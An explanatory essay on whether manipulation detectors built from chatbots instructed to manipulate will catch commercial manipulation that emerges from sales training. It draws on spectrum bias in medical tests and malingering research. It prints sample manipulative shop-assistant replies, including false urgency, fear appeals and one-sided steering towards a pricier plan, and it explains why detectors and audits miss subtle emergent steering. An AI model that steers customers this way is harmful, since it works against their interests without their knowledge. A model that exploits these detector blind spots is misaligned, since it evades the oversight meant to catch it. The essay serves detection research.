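# Do models instructed to manipulate make good reference cases for detecting commercial manipulation that emerges from training?

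## The question and the concepts it needs

Many companies use chatbots to answer customers, recommend products and take orders. These chatbots run on large language models, programs that learn to write replies from huge amounts of text, and they can manipulate customers as human salespeople can. Researchers build detectors, procedures that look for manipulation in what a model writes or in its internal workings. To build and test a detector, they need examples of manipulation, which they usually get by telling a model to manipulate and keeping what it writes. Commercial manipulation may well arise differently, when a company trains its assistant to make sales and the assistant picks up habits of steering customers that nobody asked for. Researchers don't yet know whether a detector calibrated on models told to manipulate will also catch steering that emerges from training, and any audit that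 relies on such a detector depends on the answer.

### One shop assistant in three versions

Imagine an online shop that sells photo storage. Its Basic plan costs €2 a month for 100 gigabytes, and Premium costs €10 a month for twenty times as much. A customer writes that she has 40 gigabytes of family photos and adds about 10 a year, and asks which plan to take. Basic would last her about six years, and a friend who knew the prices would tell her so.

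Suppose first that the shop's prompt (the standing instructions a model receives before the customer writes anything) tells the model to sell Premium through fear and false urgency. No offer ends tonight, but the model replies, "Honestly, people who pick Basic often regret it. Imagine losing your daughter's first steps. The Premium offer ends tonight, and I'd hate for you to miss it." This model is an instructed manipulator, meaning a model whose prompt tells it to manipulate, deceive or covertly steer the user.

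Now suppose the shop deletes the tactics from the prompt and leaves only the instruction to sell Premium. The model replies, "I'd go for Premium. You get two terabytes and priority support, so you'll never have to think about space again." Nothing in the reply is false, but it leaves out the one fact the customer needed. A goal-instructed model, like this one, is told what to sell or promote but is not told to manipulate.

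In the last version, the prompt asks the assistant to help customers and doesn't mention any plan, but the shop has trained the model on completed sales. Over many thousands of conversations, an automatic procedure strengthened the ways of replying that tended to come before a purchase, and strengthened them more when the purchase was larger. The assistant tells the customer, "Basic would fit your photos for now. Libraries do tend to grow faster than people expect, though, and a lot of families with young children are happier on Premium. Shall I set that up?"

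A considerate human might have written a single reply that gently questions a customer's choice of the cheaper plan. The problem is visible only across conversations, where the model raises the same doubt whenever a customer leans towards that plan, however little space she needs. Emergent commercial manipulation is steering of this sort that works against customers' interests and arises from training on sales, engagement or approval, without any instruction to steer.

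### Where persuasion ends

Shops may persuade, and a detector that flagged every sales pitch would be useless. The definition must therefore separate manipulation from honest persuasion, and philosophers have not agreed on how. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) does not settle on a single definition either. It sets out four properties on which definitions draw: whether training gave the system an incentive to change people, whether the system acts with intent, whether the influence is covert, and whether it does harm. An incentive here means that a behaviour raises the system's reward in training. The shop assistant trained on sales plainly had such an incentive.

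Manipulation differs from persuasion mainly in being covert. Carroll and colleagues call influence persuasion when a person knows about it and accepts it, and coercion when she knows about it but does not accept it. They treat deception as a special case of manipulation, so manipulation does not require lying. Their example is someone who tries to keep a friend off a plane by talking about real, recent crashes.

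A workable definition of manipulation by a commercial assistant is influence on a customer's choice that works against her interests and that she does not recognise for what it is. Both the harm and the covertness are open to dispute. The customer in the example knows that she is talking to a shop that wants to sell, but she does not know that the assistant mentions growing photo libraries because the remark helps to sell. Carroll and colleagues list several things a person may not know, including how a system decides, how its makers trained it and whether a system is operating at all, and they find it unclear which of these should count towards covertness. The European Commission's guidance, discussed below, also includes techniques that people notice but cannot resist.

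Harm is also hard to define. On one account cited by Carroll and colleagues, an action harms a person if she would have been better off, on balance, without it. This works well enough when someone pays €96 a year for storage she doesn't need, but badly for changes in taste or opinion, where people disagree about what "better off" means. Some influence that bypasses deliberation also looks benign. Making organ donation the default greatly raises registration, largely through inertia, and graphic pictures of the effects of smoking move people without telling them anything new. People disagree about whether advertising tailored to the individual is benign too.

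These disputes matter more for some of the three shop assistants than for others. An invented deadline counts as manipulation on almost any definition, but two careful judges would disagree about the remark on growing photo libraries. Someone who collects only instructed cases can gather many of them without noticing that the definition is unsettled, because such cases tend to be clear-cut.

### Why intent is a poor test

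In ordinary life, whether something counts as manipulation often depends on intent. A salesman who misleads a customer by mistake is careless rather than manipulative. This test gives no usable result for the assistant trained on sales. The shop's owners wanted revenue and may never have thought about how the model would get it, so the only intent left to judge is the model's own, and it may not have any.

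Carroll and colleagues offer a more sober version of that idea, in which a system intends a behaviour if the system can be understood as reasoning or planning about how the behaviour affects some objective. They report that there is no agreed way to measure this. One proposal they describe counts an action as intended, roughly, if the system had alternatives and the action served its goals at least as well as any of them, given how the system represents the world. An auditor applying this test would need to know the system's goals and how it represents the world, and nobody can simply read either from a language model.

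Dropping intent from the definition altogether also causes a problem. Systems in training sometimes try things at random, so a system might produce a covert and harmful reply once and never repeat it. Carroll and colleagues think a definition that counts such an accident as manipulation is too lax. A sensible fix is to require that the behaviour be regular. It hardly matters whether an assistant "means" to steer customers towards the more expensive plan if it does so repeatedly, in a way that tracks the reward and ignores their needs.

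European law takes a similar approach. Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act bans systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour, where this causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, from February 2025, interpret the ban as covering systems that manipulate "without any human intending them to do so". They describe two ways this can happen: the training data may contain many instances of manipulation, or a model may learn to game human feedback. Incidental manipulation falls outside the ban if the provider has taken suitable precautions.

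### Who needs to detect it

The ban has applied since February 2025, and harmful manipulation and deception is the first of the nine prohibited practices listed on the European Commission's *AI Act* page. Fines run to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Authorities have been able to enforce the bans since August 2025, but the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written early in 2026, reported that none had yet announced any action. The photo shop would probably be at little risk under Article 5, because a few euros a month is hard to call significant harm and *Recital 29* of the Act says that common, lawful commercial practices such as advertising are not in themselves harmful manipulation. Ordinary consumer law is easier to breach, since a practice need only be likely to sway an average consumer's decision to buy. On 11 November 2026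 the Commission also proposed a Digital Fairness Act against manipulative online design. It is not yet law, and *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection* (Sibony, Esposito and colleagues, 2026) leaves open whether the proposal would protect consumers well when AI agents are involved.

A regulator applying any of these rules to steering that nobody ordered will find no incriminating prompt, so it needs a way to recognise the behaviour itself. Developers need the same ability before they release a model, and so do platforms that let other businesses talk to their users. The commercial stakes on these platforms have grown quickly. By October 2026, some eight months after advertising on ChatGPT began, more than 100,000 advertisers had run campaigns there, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*. A month earlier, OpenAI's *Reimagining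 advertising with AI* had announced tests of "Sponsored Agents", chatbots similar to the photo shop's assistant that are backed by a business and open when a user clicks its advertisement. OpenAI also lets advertisers direct their spending towards the clicks most likely to end in a sale or similar result, according to AdNews' *OpenAI upgrades ChatGPT Ads* (2026). This governs the delivery of advertisements and does not train an assistant's replies on sales, but it does make figures for completed sales easy to obtain.

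### Detectors, reference cases and measures of accuracy

A detector is any procedure that scores a reply, a conversation or a model's internal state for manipulation or deception. It might be a second language model that checks transcripts against a list of tactics, or an activation probe, which is a simple classifier that uses the numbers a model computes internally rather than the text it writes. Somebody has to choose the threshold score above which the detector raises a flag.

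Developers use reference cases, which are examples known to be manipulative, in three steps. They train the detector on them, which determines the features it looks for. They set its threshold so that it catches enough of the reference cases without flagging too many innocent conversations. Finally, they estimate the finished detector's accuracy on reference cases they held back. Using one source of cases for all three steps is dangerous, because a detector that has learned that source's peculiarities will score well by recognising them.

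Suppose a developer tries a detector on 1,000 conversations, of which 100 are manipulative:

| | Manipulative | Innocent |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Not flagged | 20 | 810 |
| Total | 100 | 900 |

Sensitivity, also called the true positive rate, is the share of true cases that the detector flags, here 80 out of 100, or 80%. The false positive rate is the share of innocent examples that it flags, here 90 out of 900, or 10%. Specificity is one minus the false positive rate, or 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of sensitivity and specificity at a fixed threshold. Here it is 0.85, while a detector that guesses at random scores 0.5.

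All of these figures change when the threshold moves, but AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not, because it measures only how well the scores rank the cases. It is the chance that a random manipulative conversation scores above a random innocent one, so 0.5 is equivalent to guessing and 1.0 is perfect. Calculating it requires the individual scores, which the table does not include. With 100 manipulative and 900 innocent conversations, there are 90,000 possible pairs of one manipulative and one innocent conversation, and an AUROC of 0.93 would mean that the manipulative one scores higher in 83,700 of them.

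A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss most manipulation at the threshold its developer chooses. Suppose innocent replies score around 0.2, replies from instructed manipulators around 0.9, and manipulative replies from a sales-trained assistant around 0.5. The detector ranks both kinds of manipulation above the innocent replies, so its AUROC is perfect for each. But a developer who has seen only the instructed replies may reasonably set the threshold at 0.7, and the detector will then miss nearly all of the sales-trained assistant's manipulation.

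### Why instructed cases are the default

Researchers use instructed cases because they are easy to make, not because they are convinced that these cases resemble manipulation that emerges from training. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied goal-instructed models by writing a prompt that suggested favouring sponsoring airlines' flights. They could then run 100 trials for every combination of model, reasoning setting and customer's social standing, across 23 models. Adding one more sentence to such a prompt would instruct the models to manipulate. Researchers also control everything else in the set-up, so they can run the same customer's question with and without the instruction. This gives them matched pairs, which no deployed system will provide.

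The prompt also provides a label automatically, but the label records what the researcher asked for, and the model may do something else. In the experiment by Wu and colleagues, Claude 4.5 Opus recommended the more expensive, sponsored flight only 28% of the time. Their prompt was a suggestion, and a firm order to manipulate would presumably have more effect. But models can also refuse firm orders or follow them only weakly, so someone still has to read the replies to check the labels.

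Confirmed emergent cases are scarce and will remain so for some time. One reply proves little, so an investigator needs many conversations, some idea of what the customers would otherwise have chosen, and knowledge of how the company trained the model, all of which companies hold. Carroll and colleagues, writing mostly about the recommender systems that choose posts and videos, point out that a company has little reason to give outsiders access when the most likely publishable finding would embarrass it. Customers' own reports are also unreliable, because people often misjudge how a system works and the question itself can prompt them to agree that they were influenced.

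### Severity and kind

Instructed cases can mislead in two ways, and the remedy depends on which is at work.

The less serious problem is a difference in severity, where the cases that matter in practice are milder versions of the reference cases. Suppose 80% of the instructed conversations are blatant and 20% are mild, and the detector flags 95% of the blatant ones and 40% of the mild ones. Its measured sensitivity is 84%. If only 10% of emergent conversations are blatant and 90% are mild, the same detector will catch about 46% of them. Anyone who can grade severity and knows roughly how mild the real cases are can predict this drop by reweighting the old results, without testing any emergent cases. Medical researchers call this kind of error spectrum bias.

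It is worse if the cases differ in kind, so that equally severe cases carry different signals depending on how they came about. An instructed manipulator has an order to manipulate in its prompt, and an activation probe may learn to recognise that order. A text-based detector may learn the stock tactics that models produce on request, such as countdowns and guilt. The assistant trained on sales has no such order and may use phrasing that appears in no list of tactics. Suppose the detector flags only half of the blatant emergent conversations and a tenth of the mild ones, giving a true sensitivity of 14%. Reweighting by severity would still give 46%, and nothing in the instructed data would indicate the error.

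Both differences may be present at once, so a low detection rate on emergent cases does not by itself show which one is responsible. Separating them requires comparing instructed and emergent cases of the same severity, and the origin of at least some of the emergent cases must be certain.

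## How the choice of cases distorts a test's measured accuracy

Doctors learned that severity affects a test's accuracy when tests that had seemed promising later failed. Measuring the accuracy of a medical test, like that of a manipulation detector, requires known cases, and the easiest to find are patients who are already very ill. When doctors then use the test in ordinary practice on people whose illness is early or mild, it misses many of them.

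### A blood test for bowel cancer

Carcinoembryonic antigen (CEA) is a substance that bowel tumours release into the blood. In 1969 Phil Gold's group in Montreal reported a way of measuring it, and found it in 35 of 36 patients with cancer of the colon or rectum and in no healthy person. Other hospitals could not match this. In *Evaluation of a radioimmunoassay for carcinoembryonic antigen of the human digestive system* (1972), LeBel, Deodhar and Brown at the Cleveland Clinic followed Gold's procedure with materials he supplied and detected only 65% of bowel cancers. After improving the procedure they detected 82%, or 46 of 56. But the improved test was also positive in 14 of 18 patients with deep inflammation of the bowel wall and in 8 of 12 with diverticulitis (small inflamed pouches in the bowel). None of these patients showed any sign of cancer under the microscope.

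Ransohoff and Feinstein used CEA as one of two examples in a 1978 article on why so many tests turned out to be worthless after an optimistic introduction. Elie and Coste (2008), in *A methodological framework to distinguish spectrum effects from spectrum biases*, credit that article with the first report of spectrum bias. Ransohoff and Feinstein argued that a study needs a broad range of patients both with and without the disease. If either range is too narrow, the test can look falsely good. They also argued that whoever interprets the test and whoever establishes the true diagnosis must work independently of each other.

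Early studies disagreed about whether the amount of CEA in the blood is linked to tumour stage. LeBel and colleagues found no link, but another group did. A later paper, *A novel multiplex-protein array for serum diagnostics of colon cancer*, reports results for CEA combined with a second blood marker, at a threshold where 86% of people without cancer tested negative. The combination detected 21% of stage I cancers, 48% of stage II, 39% of stage III and 93% of stage IV, when the cancer has spread to distant organs. Each group had fewer than 30 patients, so the reversal between stages II and III probably means nothing, but the difference between stages I and IV is too large to dismiss. A researcher who recruited only stage IV patients would have reported that the test misses 7% of cancers, rather than the 79% they would have reported with only stage I patients.

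*Use of Tumor Markers in Gastrointestinal Cancers* pooled published studies and found that CEA alone has a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 86% for bowel cancer.

### Very sick cases and very healthy controls

Gold's patients and his healthy volunteers came from different places, as is usual when a test is new. In a case-control validation, researchers separately recruit people they know have the disease and people they know do not. Rutjes, Reitsma and colleagues (2005), in *Case-control and two-gate designs in diagnostic accuracy studies*, call this a two-gate design, because cases and controls enter under different criteria. In a single-gate design, everyone enters for the same reason, typically a symptom that makes a doctor suspect the disease, and the researchers find out afterwards who has it. A collection of instructed manipulators paired with ordinary assistants is a two-gate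 design, in which one prompt produces all the cases and another all the controls.

Two errors follow, and either can occur without the other. Pavlou, Kurtz and Song (2021) write in *Diagnostic Accuracy Studies in Radiology* that the cases in such studies tend to be "the sickest of the sick", which inflates sensitivity. They describe the controls as the "healthiest of the healthy", which inflates specificity.

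The Cleveland figures show how much the choice of controls alone can change a test's measured accuracy. In the second series, 12 of 14 healthy people tested negative, a specificity of 86%, but only 10 of 38 patients with inflamed bowels did, a specificity of 26%. Sensitivity is 82% either way, since the cancer patients are the same. The comparison with inflamed bowels is much closer to the one a doctor needs, because bowel inflammation can cause symptoms like those of cancer and healthy people rarely ask for a test. Another group found a positive result in only one of 41 patients with colitis, and that patient turned out to have cancer. LeBel and colleagues suspected that the results differed because their own patients were ill enough to need surgery, while most of the other group's were outpatients.

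For a manipulation detector, the equivalent of a patient with colitis is an honest sales pitch. Suppose a customer of the photo shop has 400 gigabytes of video, and the assistant correctly and enthusiastically tells her that she needs Premium. A detector that flags enthusiasm for Premium will wrongly flag this reply. If the developer's innocent examples are all questions about opening hours and passwords, nobody will discover this error before the detector is in use.

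Healthy controls do not always inflate a test's measured accuracy this much. *Accuracy of Presepsin in Sepsis Diagnosis* reviews trials of a blood marker for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The AUROC was 0.90 in six trials whose controls included healthy people and 0.85 in four trials whose controls all had inflammation without infection. The review did not test whether the difference could be due to chance.

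Controls can also differ from cases in ways unrelated to the disease. Slides published by the National Academies (2020) describe a blood test for prostate cancer, based on patterns of small proteins, that reached nearly 100% sensitivity and specificity in 2006. The cancer patients were all men and their average age was 67, while the controls' average age was 35 and 58% were women. A test that recognised older men would have done well in that study without detecting any cancer. According to the slides, the investigators, reviewers and editors all failed to note the difference. Recruiting patients with smaller tumours would not have exposed this problem, because they too would have been men, most of them older.

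Recruiting cases and controls separately distorts measured accuracy, but comparing known cases with known controls is harmless if both come from the same pool. *Advantages of the nested case-control design in diagnostic research* demonstrates this with 1,295 patients suspected by their doctors of having the same disease. Cases and controls sampled from that group gave much the same accuracy as the full study. Even so, two-gate designs remain common, accounting for 38 of the 56 studies in *Diagnostic Accuracy of Liquid Biomarkers for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis of Endometrial Cancer*, a 2022 review. Rutjes and colleagues see a use for them early in a test's development, since a test that cannot distinguish the very sick from the very healthy is not worth pursuing. For judging how a test will perform in practice, they want case-control studies to closely mimic single-gate studies.

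### How large the distortion is

Researchers who compare studies of many different tests generally summarize accuracy in one number, the diagnostic odds ratio. This is the odds that a person with the disease tests positive, divided by the odds that a person without it does. The detector in the earlier example flags 80 of 100 manipulative conversations and 90 of 900 innocent ones. The odds of being flagged are 80 to 20, or 4, for the manipulative conversations and 90 to 810, or one ninth, for the innocent ones. The diagnostic odds ratio is therefore 36, compared with 1 for a test that does no better than chance.

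If case-control studies of a test give a ratio of 108 and better-designed studies of the same test give 36, the case-control design has inflated accuracy threefold on this scale. *Empirical Evidence of Design-Related Bias in Studies of Diagnostic Tests* (Lijmer, Mol and colleagues, 1999) also found a threefold inflation on average, according to Pavlou and colleagues. It used a regression model on 184 studies of 218 tests to compare studies that had a given flaw with studies that did not.

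A larger analysis in 2006 covered 487 studies from 31 meta-analyses. Its statistical model let the effect of a flaw vary from one test to another, unlike the earlier model. Diagnostic odds ratios were 4.9 times as high in studies that compared severe cases with healthy controls as in studies of ordinary clinical groups. This was the largest distortion in the analysis and also the least certain, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.6 to 37.3, because only five studies used the design. Those five studies covered two tests, and the inflation was severe for a laboratory test for bacterial infection but much smaller for a questionnaire about drinking.

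Milder forms of selection had smaller effects, with more precise estimates. Studies that did not enrol every eligible patient in sequence had ratios 1.5 times as high (interval 1.0 to 2.1), and studies that collected their data retrospectively had ratios 1.6 times as high (1.1 to 2.2). Selection can also lower measured accuracy. Studies that chose patients because a doctor had referred them for the test had ratios 0.5 times as high (0.3 to 0.9). The researchers guessed that patients who obviously have or don't have the condition aren't sent for the test, which leaves those who are hard to diagnose.

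Odds ratios are hard to picture, so it helps to turn them back into sensitivities. Suppose a case-control study finds a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%, and suppose for simplicity that the specificity is right and all the inflation is in the sensitivity. Dividing the ratio of 36 by the inflation, and working backwards, gives the sensitivity to expect in practice:

| Inflation of the diagnostic odds ratio | Sensitivity in practice |
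|---|---|
| 0.6 (lower limit, 2006 analysis) | 87% |
| 1 (no distortion) | 80% |
| 3 (average, Lijmer and colleagues) | 57% |
| 4.9 (average, 2006 analysis) | 45% |
| 37.3 (upper limit, 2006 analysis) | 10% |

A developer who knows only that a detector was validated on extreme cases and easy controls therefore knows very little about its sensitivity in use. The averages suggest that sensitivity will be much lower than it was in validation, but there is no standard correction to apply to the reported figure.

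Individual tests can show larger effects than these averages. Pavlou and colleagues describe a meta-analysis of magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) for detecting ruptured silicone breast implants. Accuracy was 14 times as high in studies of women with symptoms of rupture as in studies of women without symptoms, and twice as high as in studies that included both. Ratios this large make sense only on an odds scale. Women without symptoms depend most on the scan because nothing else suggests that anything is wrong, and customers whom an assistant covertly steers are in a similar position.

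Leaving out awkward cases can also inflate a test's measured accuracy. One team that used ultrasound to look for leg clots in every eligible patient in turn found a sensitivity of 70%, while studies that selected their patients reported 100%. Pavlou and colleagues suggest that those studies may have excluded complex patients or ambiguous scans. They also cite an analysis of heart artery scans, some of them unreadable. Counting each unreadable scan as an error gave an area under the curve of 0.93, while more lenient treatments gave 0.96 to 0.99. A set of manipulative replies has the same problem if its builders discard those on which human raters disagree. The discarded replies probably resemble emergent steering more closely than the ones that remain.

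Most of these comparisons are between studies that differ in many ways. An experiment on American police officers comes closer to varying severity alone. Some officers train as "drug recognition experts", who examine drivers and give an opinion on whether drugs have impaired them. *The methodological quality of three foundational law enforcement drug influence evaluation validation studies* (Kane, 2013) examines the research that American courts hear about these officers' accuracy. In the laboratory study it covers, volunteers took the same drugs at different doses. For every drug tested at more than one dose, the officers were worse at spotting people on the lower dose. The study highlighted accuracies from volunteers who had taken three and six times the usual prescription.

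The two field studies that Kane reviewed had no low-dose group, because they included only drivers whom police had already arrested. One of them also excluded drivers unless their impairment was apparent on a "cursory exam". The officers' skill at recognising drug use in these drivers is weak evidence of how well they would do with someone whose impairment is in doubt.

### When the mix of cases matters less

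However, a later analysis of 705 studies from 49 meta-analyses found no statistically significant average difference in measured accuracy between case-control and other designs. The effects varied so much between tests, in both size and direction, that they were hard to predict. This weakens any claim that case-control validation always inflates accuracy by a fixed factor. But it could still badly misstate the accuracy of a particular test, because large errors in opposite directions can average out to near zero.

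*Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis*, a review by Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), covers a test whose measured accuracy seems not to have depended much on how studies chose their participants. Xpert checks tissue or pus from the spine for DNA of the tuberculosis bacterium. Across nine studies, its sensitivity was 77% and its specificity close to 100%. Four of the studies had recruited separate control groups. When Ye and colleagues removed those four, sensitivity was 80% and specificity 99%. The interval for sensitivity in the remaining five studies ran from 59% to 92%, which is too wide to rule out a moderate distortion, but the result doesn't support a threefold inflation.

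The test's specificity probably stays steady because the test looks for tuberculosis DNA. People without tuberculosis have none in their spines, whether they are healthy or have severe back pain from another infection, so the choice of controls hardly matters. No equivalent marker is known for manipulation, and the disputes over its definition in Section 1 make it doubtful that one exists. Detectors have to rely on signs such as urgency, omission or flattery, which honest replies also contain to varying degrees.

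The choice of who counted as a case changed the results for Xpert. When Ye and colleagues counted only patients whose bacteria grew in a laboratory culture, sensitivity rose to 94% and specificity fell to 62%. Cultures often fail when a sample contains few bacteria, so this definition excluded patients whom Xpert was also more likely to miss. The excluded patients whom Xpert did detect were counted as false alarms. Labels taken from a prompt can similarly leave out manipulation that nobody requested and cause correct detections of it to be counted as false alarms.

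Some researchers also question whether "bias" is the right word. In 2002 Mulherin and Miller discussed "spectrum effect" as an alternative, and Pavlou and colleagues explain that the term reflects the fact that an estimate from a narrow group of patients is valid for that group. This reasoning is fair, because a sensitivity of 91% on mostly blatant, instructed manipulation may accurately measure how well a detector catches manipulation of that kind. The error is in quoting the same figure for the detector's performance on a deployed shop assistant.

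Elie and Coste call it a spectrum effect when sensitivity or specificity differs between groups of patients, and spectrum bias only when the difference also changes what a result implies about the patient. They measure this change with likelihood ratios. The positive likelihood ratio is sensitivity divided by the false positive rate, and a positive result multiplies the odds of disease by this ratio. If a test flags twice the proportion of both sick and healthy people in one group as in another, the ratio is the same in both groups, so a positive result is equally strong evidence of disease in each.

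They applied this to cervical smears from 1,781 women, all of whom also had an examination with a magnifying instrument and, where needed, a biopsy. Some of the women had come for routine screening, and others because an earlier smear had looked abnormal:

| | Routine screening | Referral clinic |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 1,320 | 461 |
| Women with disease | 70 (5%) | 285 (62%) |
| Sensitivity | 70% | 93% |
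| Specificity | 94% | 60% |
| Positive likelihood ratio | 12.3 | 2.3 |

This is spectrum bias even under the stricter definition. After a positive smear, a woman in the screening group has about a 41% chance of having the disease, but a doctor who used the likelihood ratio from the referral clinic would estimate it at about 12%.

Part of the gap arose because the people reading the smears in routine work knew each woman's history. When two pathologists read the same slides without it, sensitivity was 75% in screening and 89% in the referral clinic, and in Elie and Coste's model the setting by itself no longer changed the likelihood ratios. A language model that checks transcripts for manipulation could be influenced in the same way if it has access to the seller's prompt. An instruction to manipulate may make it more likely to judge ambiguous remarks manipulative, and there will be no such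 instruction when the manipulation emerges from training.

The distinction between effect and bias helps a doctor decide what to tell a patient who has tested positive, but it is less useful to an auditor whose detector has found almost nothing in a company's transcripts. Whether that result is reassuring depends heavily on the detector's sensitivity, so a change in sensitivity is enough to mislead the auditor even when the positive likelihood ratio stays the same.

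### Correcting for severity

The reweighting by severity in Section 1 used two levels, blatant and mild, but any number will do. A case at a given level has some chance of being flagged, and the detector's overall sensitivity is the average of these chances, weighted by how common each level is:

overall sensitivity = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + … + pₖsₖ

Here p₁ is the share of all cases that fall at the first level, s₁ is the share of those cases that the detector flags, and so on for all k levels. The shares p₁ to pₖ add up to 1. The formula is exact, because it adds up the flagged cases at each level and divides by the total number of cases.

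The smear results can serve as a check, with the two settings as the levels. Of the 355 women with disease, 20% came from screening, where sensitivity was 70%, and 80% from the referral clinic, where it was 93%. The weighted sum is 0.20 × 0.70 + 0.80 × 0.93, or about 88%. That figure is correct for this particular collection of women, but it overstates the smear's sensitivity in screening and understates it in the referral clinic.

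Now take a detector that flags 98% of blatant manipulation, 80% of moderate manipulation and 20% of subtle manipulation. Its developer tests it on instructed cases, most of which are blatant. The emergent cases it will meet later are mostly subtle:

| Level | Sensitivity at this level | Share of reference cases | Contribution | Share of target cases | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blatant | 0.98 | 80% | 0.784 | 5% | 0.049 |
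| Moderate | 0.80 | 15% | 0.120 | 25% | 0.200 |
| Subtle | 0.20 | 5% | 0.010 | 70% | 0.140 |
| Total | | 100% | 0.914 | 100% | 0.389 |

In an example with invented numbers, the developer measures a sensitivity of 91.4% on its reference cases, but the same detector at the same threshold will catch 38.9% of cases in which commercial manipulation emerged from training.

The false positive rate likewise depends on the mix of innocent conversations, just as the detection rate depends on the mix of severity levels. Suppose a detector flags 1% of routine service questions and 30% of honest sales pitches. If 95% of the developer's innocent examples are routine questions and the rest are honest pitches, the measured false positive rate is about 2.5%. In a shop where 40% of innocent conversations contain an honest pitch and the rest are routine questions, the rate will be 12.6%.

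Reweighting needs a good estimate for every level, including the rare ones, which is harder to get than the table suggests. If the developer has 200 reference cases and 5% are subtle, there are only ten subtle cases. If the detector flags two of them, the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity to subtle cases runs from about 6% to 51%. Since subtle cases make up 70% of the target, the corrected overall figure could be between roughly 29% and 61%, before allowing for uncertainty about the other levels or the target mix. Adding a thousand blatant cases would not narrow this range.

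### When the correction fails

The calculation also assumes that the test's sensitivity at each level is the same for the target cases as for the reference cases, whatever produced them. The reference data cannot confirm this. For example, if the test has a 20% chance of flagging a subtle instructed reply, it must also have a 20% chance of flagging a subtle emergent one.

The assumption can fail because the levels are too coarse. *A novel blood based triage test for colorectal cancer in primary care* quotes pooled figures for a stool test that looks for traces of blood. The stool test's sensitivity is 79% to 82% for bowel cancers at stages III and IV and 73% to 80% at stages I and II, but 40% for T1 tumours, which have only begun to grow into the bowel wall and count as early-stage. Reweighting by only "early" and "late" would therefore overestimate sensitivity for a screening programme that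 finds many T1 tumours. Finer levels would solve this problem if someone can grade the cases that finely.

A difference in kind is harder to correct. For example, in one field study covered by Kane's review, officers predicted which drugs laboratory tests would find in the drivers they had examined, and these predictions counted as evidence that the officers could recognise impairment. But the officers could also question and search the drivers, and Kane calculates that as many as 80% of the predictions may have come in cases where the driver had confessed to taking drugs or a search had found some. An officer who has heard a driver admit to using cocaine can predict cocaine without noticing anything about how she moves or speaks. That officer may do far worse with a driver who is just as impaired but makes no confession and carries no drugs. Grading the drivers by dose would not reveal this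 problem, because the confessions helped with heavy and light doses alike.

If a detector has learned to recognise an order to manipulate, that order has the same role as the confession. Suppose the detector's sensitivity to emergent cases, which lack the order, is 70% for blatant manipulation, 40% for moderate and 5% for subtle. With the same target mix as before, its true sensitivity is 0.05 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.70 × 0.05, or 17%, but the developer who reweighted correctly still expects 38.9%.

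The fall from 91.4% to 17% is 74.4 percentage points. Changing the mix of severity while keeping the old sensitivities accounts for 52.5 points, and then changing the sensitivities accounts for the other 21.9. This second part could instead be larger or zero, or negative if emergent steering were easier to spot than instructed steering of the same severity.

A fairly small number of emergent cases can reveal a large failure. If the detector caught 20% of subtle emergent cases, it should flag about eight out of forty. It would flag two or fewer by chance less than once in a hundred trials. A developer who saw that result could drop the assumption of equal sensitivity, as long as the forty cases were manipulative, subtle and certain to have arisen without an instruction.

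## What studies of people instructed to lie or feign found

Psychologists have been short of real cases of faking and lying for decades, because people who fake an illness for compensation or lie to the police have good reason not to tell a researcher. They therefore ask volunteers to fake or lie, and try out their tests on them. They have also compared these instructed cases with real ones, in studies of feigned illness, personality tests and lying. The findings vary from one test to the next, partly because researchers had to find a way to decide which cases were real.

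### Feigned illness

Malingering means inventing or grossly exaggerating symptoms for an outside reward, such as compensation or a lighter sentence. Researchers validate tests for it mainly with two designs, which the psychologist Richard Rogers regards as complementary. In a simulation design, they randomly assign volunteers to fake a disorder or answer honestly, and usually also compare the fakers with genuine patients. They know who is faking, but the volunteers have little at stake. In a known-groups design, they study people from real assessments, where the stakes are real, and use an independent method to separate the malingerers from the honest. Some of the resulting labels may be wrong. Rogers wants at least 90% of them to be correct, and researchers exclude borderline cases to reach that level.

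One strict way to identify malingerers is a memory test with two possible answers to each question. Someone who remembers nothing will get about half right by guessing. Someone who gets only 15 out of 50 almost certainly knew the answers and avoided them, since guessing produces a score that low about three times in a thousand. The method gives trustworthy labels, but it selects people who greatly exaggerate their deficits. A more careful malingerer who gets 27 right is left out of the study, so the real cases in a known-groups study can be just as blatant as the simulated ones.

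Wrong labels instead shrink the gap between the two groups' average scores. If a tenth of the supposed malingerers are honest patients, the gap shrinks by about a tenth. A difference between the two designs may therefore reflect how patients were sorted as well as any difference between simulators and malingerers.

Tests for faked memory and thinking problems work fairly well overall. *Detection of Inadequate Effort on Neuropsychological Testing* (Sollman and Berry, 2011) pooled studies of five such tests. Feigners and honest patients differed by 1.55 standard deviations on average (d = 1.55). If both groups' scores follow bell curves of equal width, that difference corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.86. At the published thresholds, the tests caught 69% of feigners and wrongly flagged 10% of honest patients.

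People instructed to fake mental illness were easier to detect than independently identified malingerers on at least one widely used questionnaire, the Personality Assessment Inventory. Hawes and Boccaccini (2009), in *Detection of Overreporting of Psychopathology on the Personality Assessment Inventory*, pooled results for its three measures of exaggeration. Among people who had received no coaching, the effects ranged from d = 1.13 to d = 1.48, and were larger in simulation studies than in studies of malingerers. In another study, several instruments separated simulators from healthy controls well, but were noticeably worse at separating suspected malingerers from psychiatric patients. Both the cases and the controls differed between those two comparisons, so the study can't show how much of the drop came from the malingerers.

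Simulators can also be harder to detect than malingerers. *Detection of malingering*, an evaluation of the Chinese version of a structured interview about psychiatric symptoms, used both designs. The interview caught only 20% of the simulators but 85% of the malingerers in the known-groups comparison, and it flagged no honest person in either. A developer who had tested it only on simulators would probably have abandoned it. The simulators may have feigned too timidly, or the known-groups sorting may have included only obvious malingerers.

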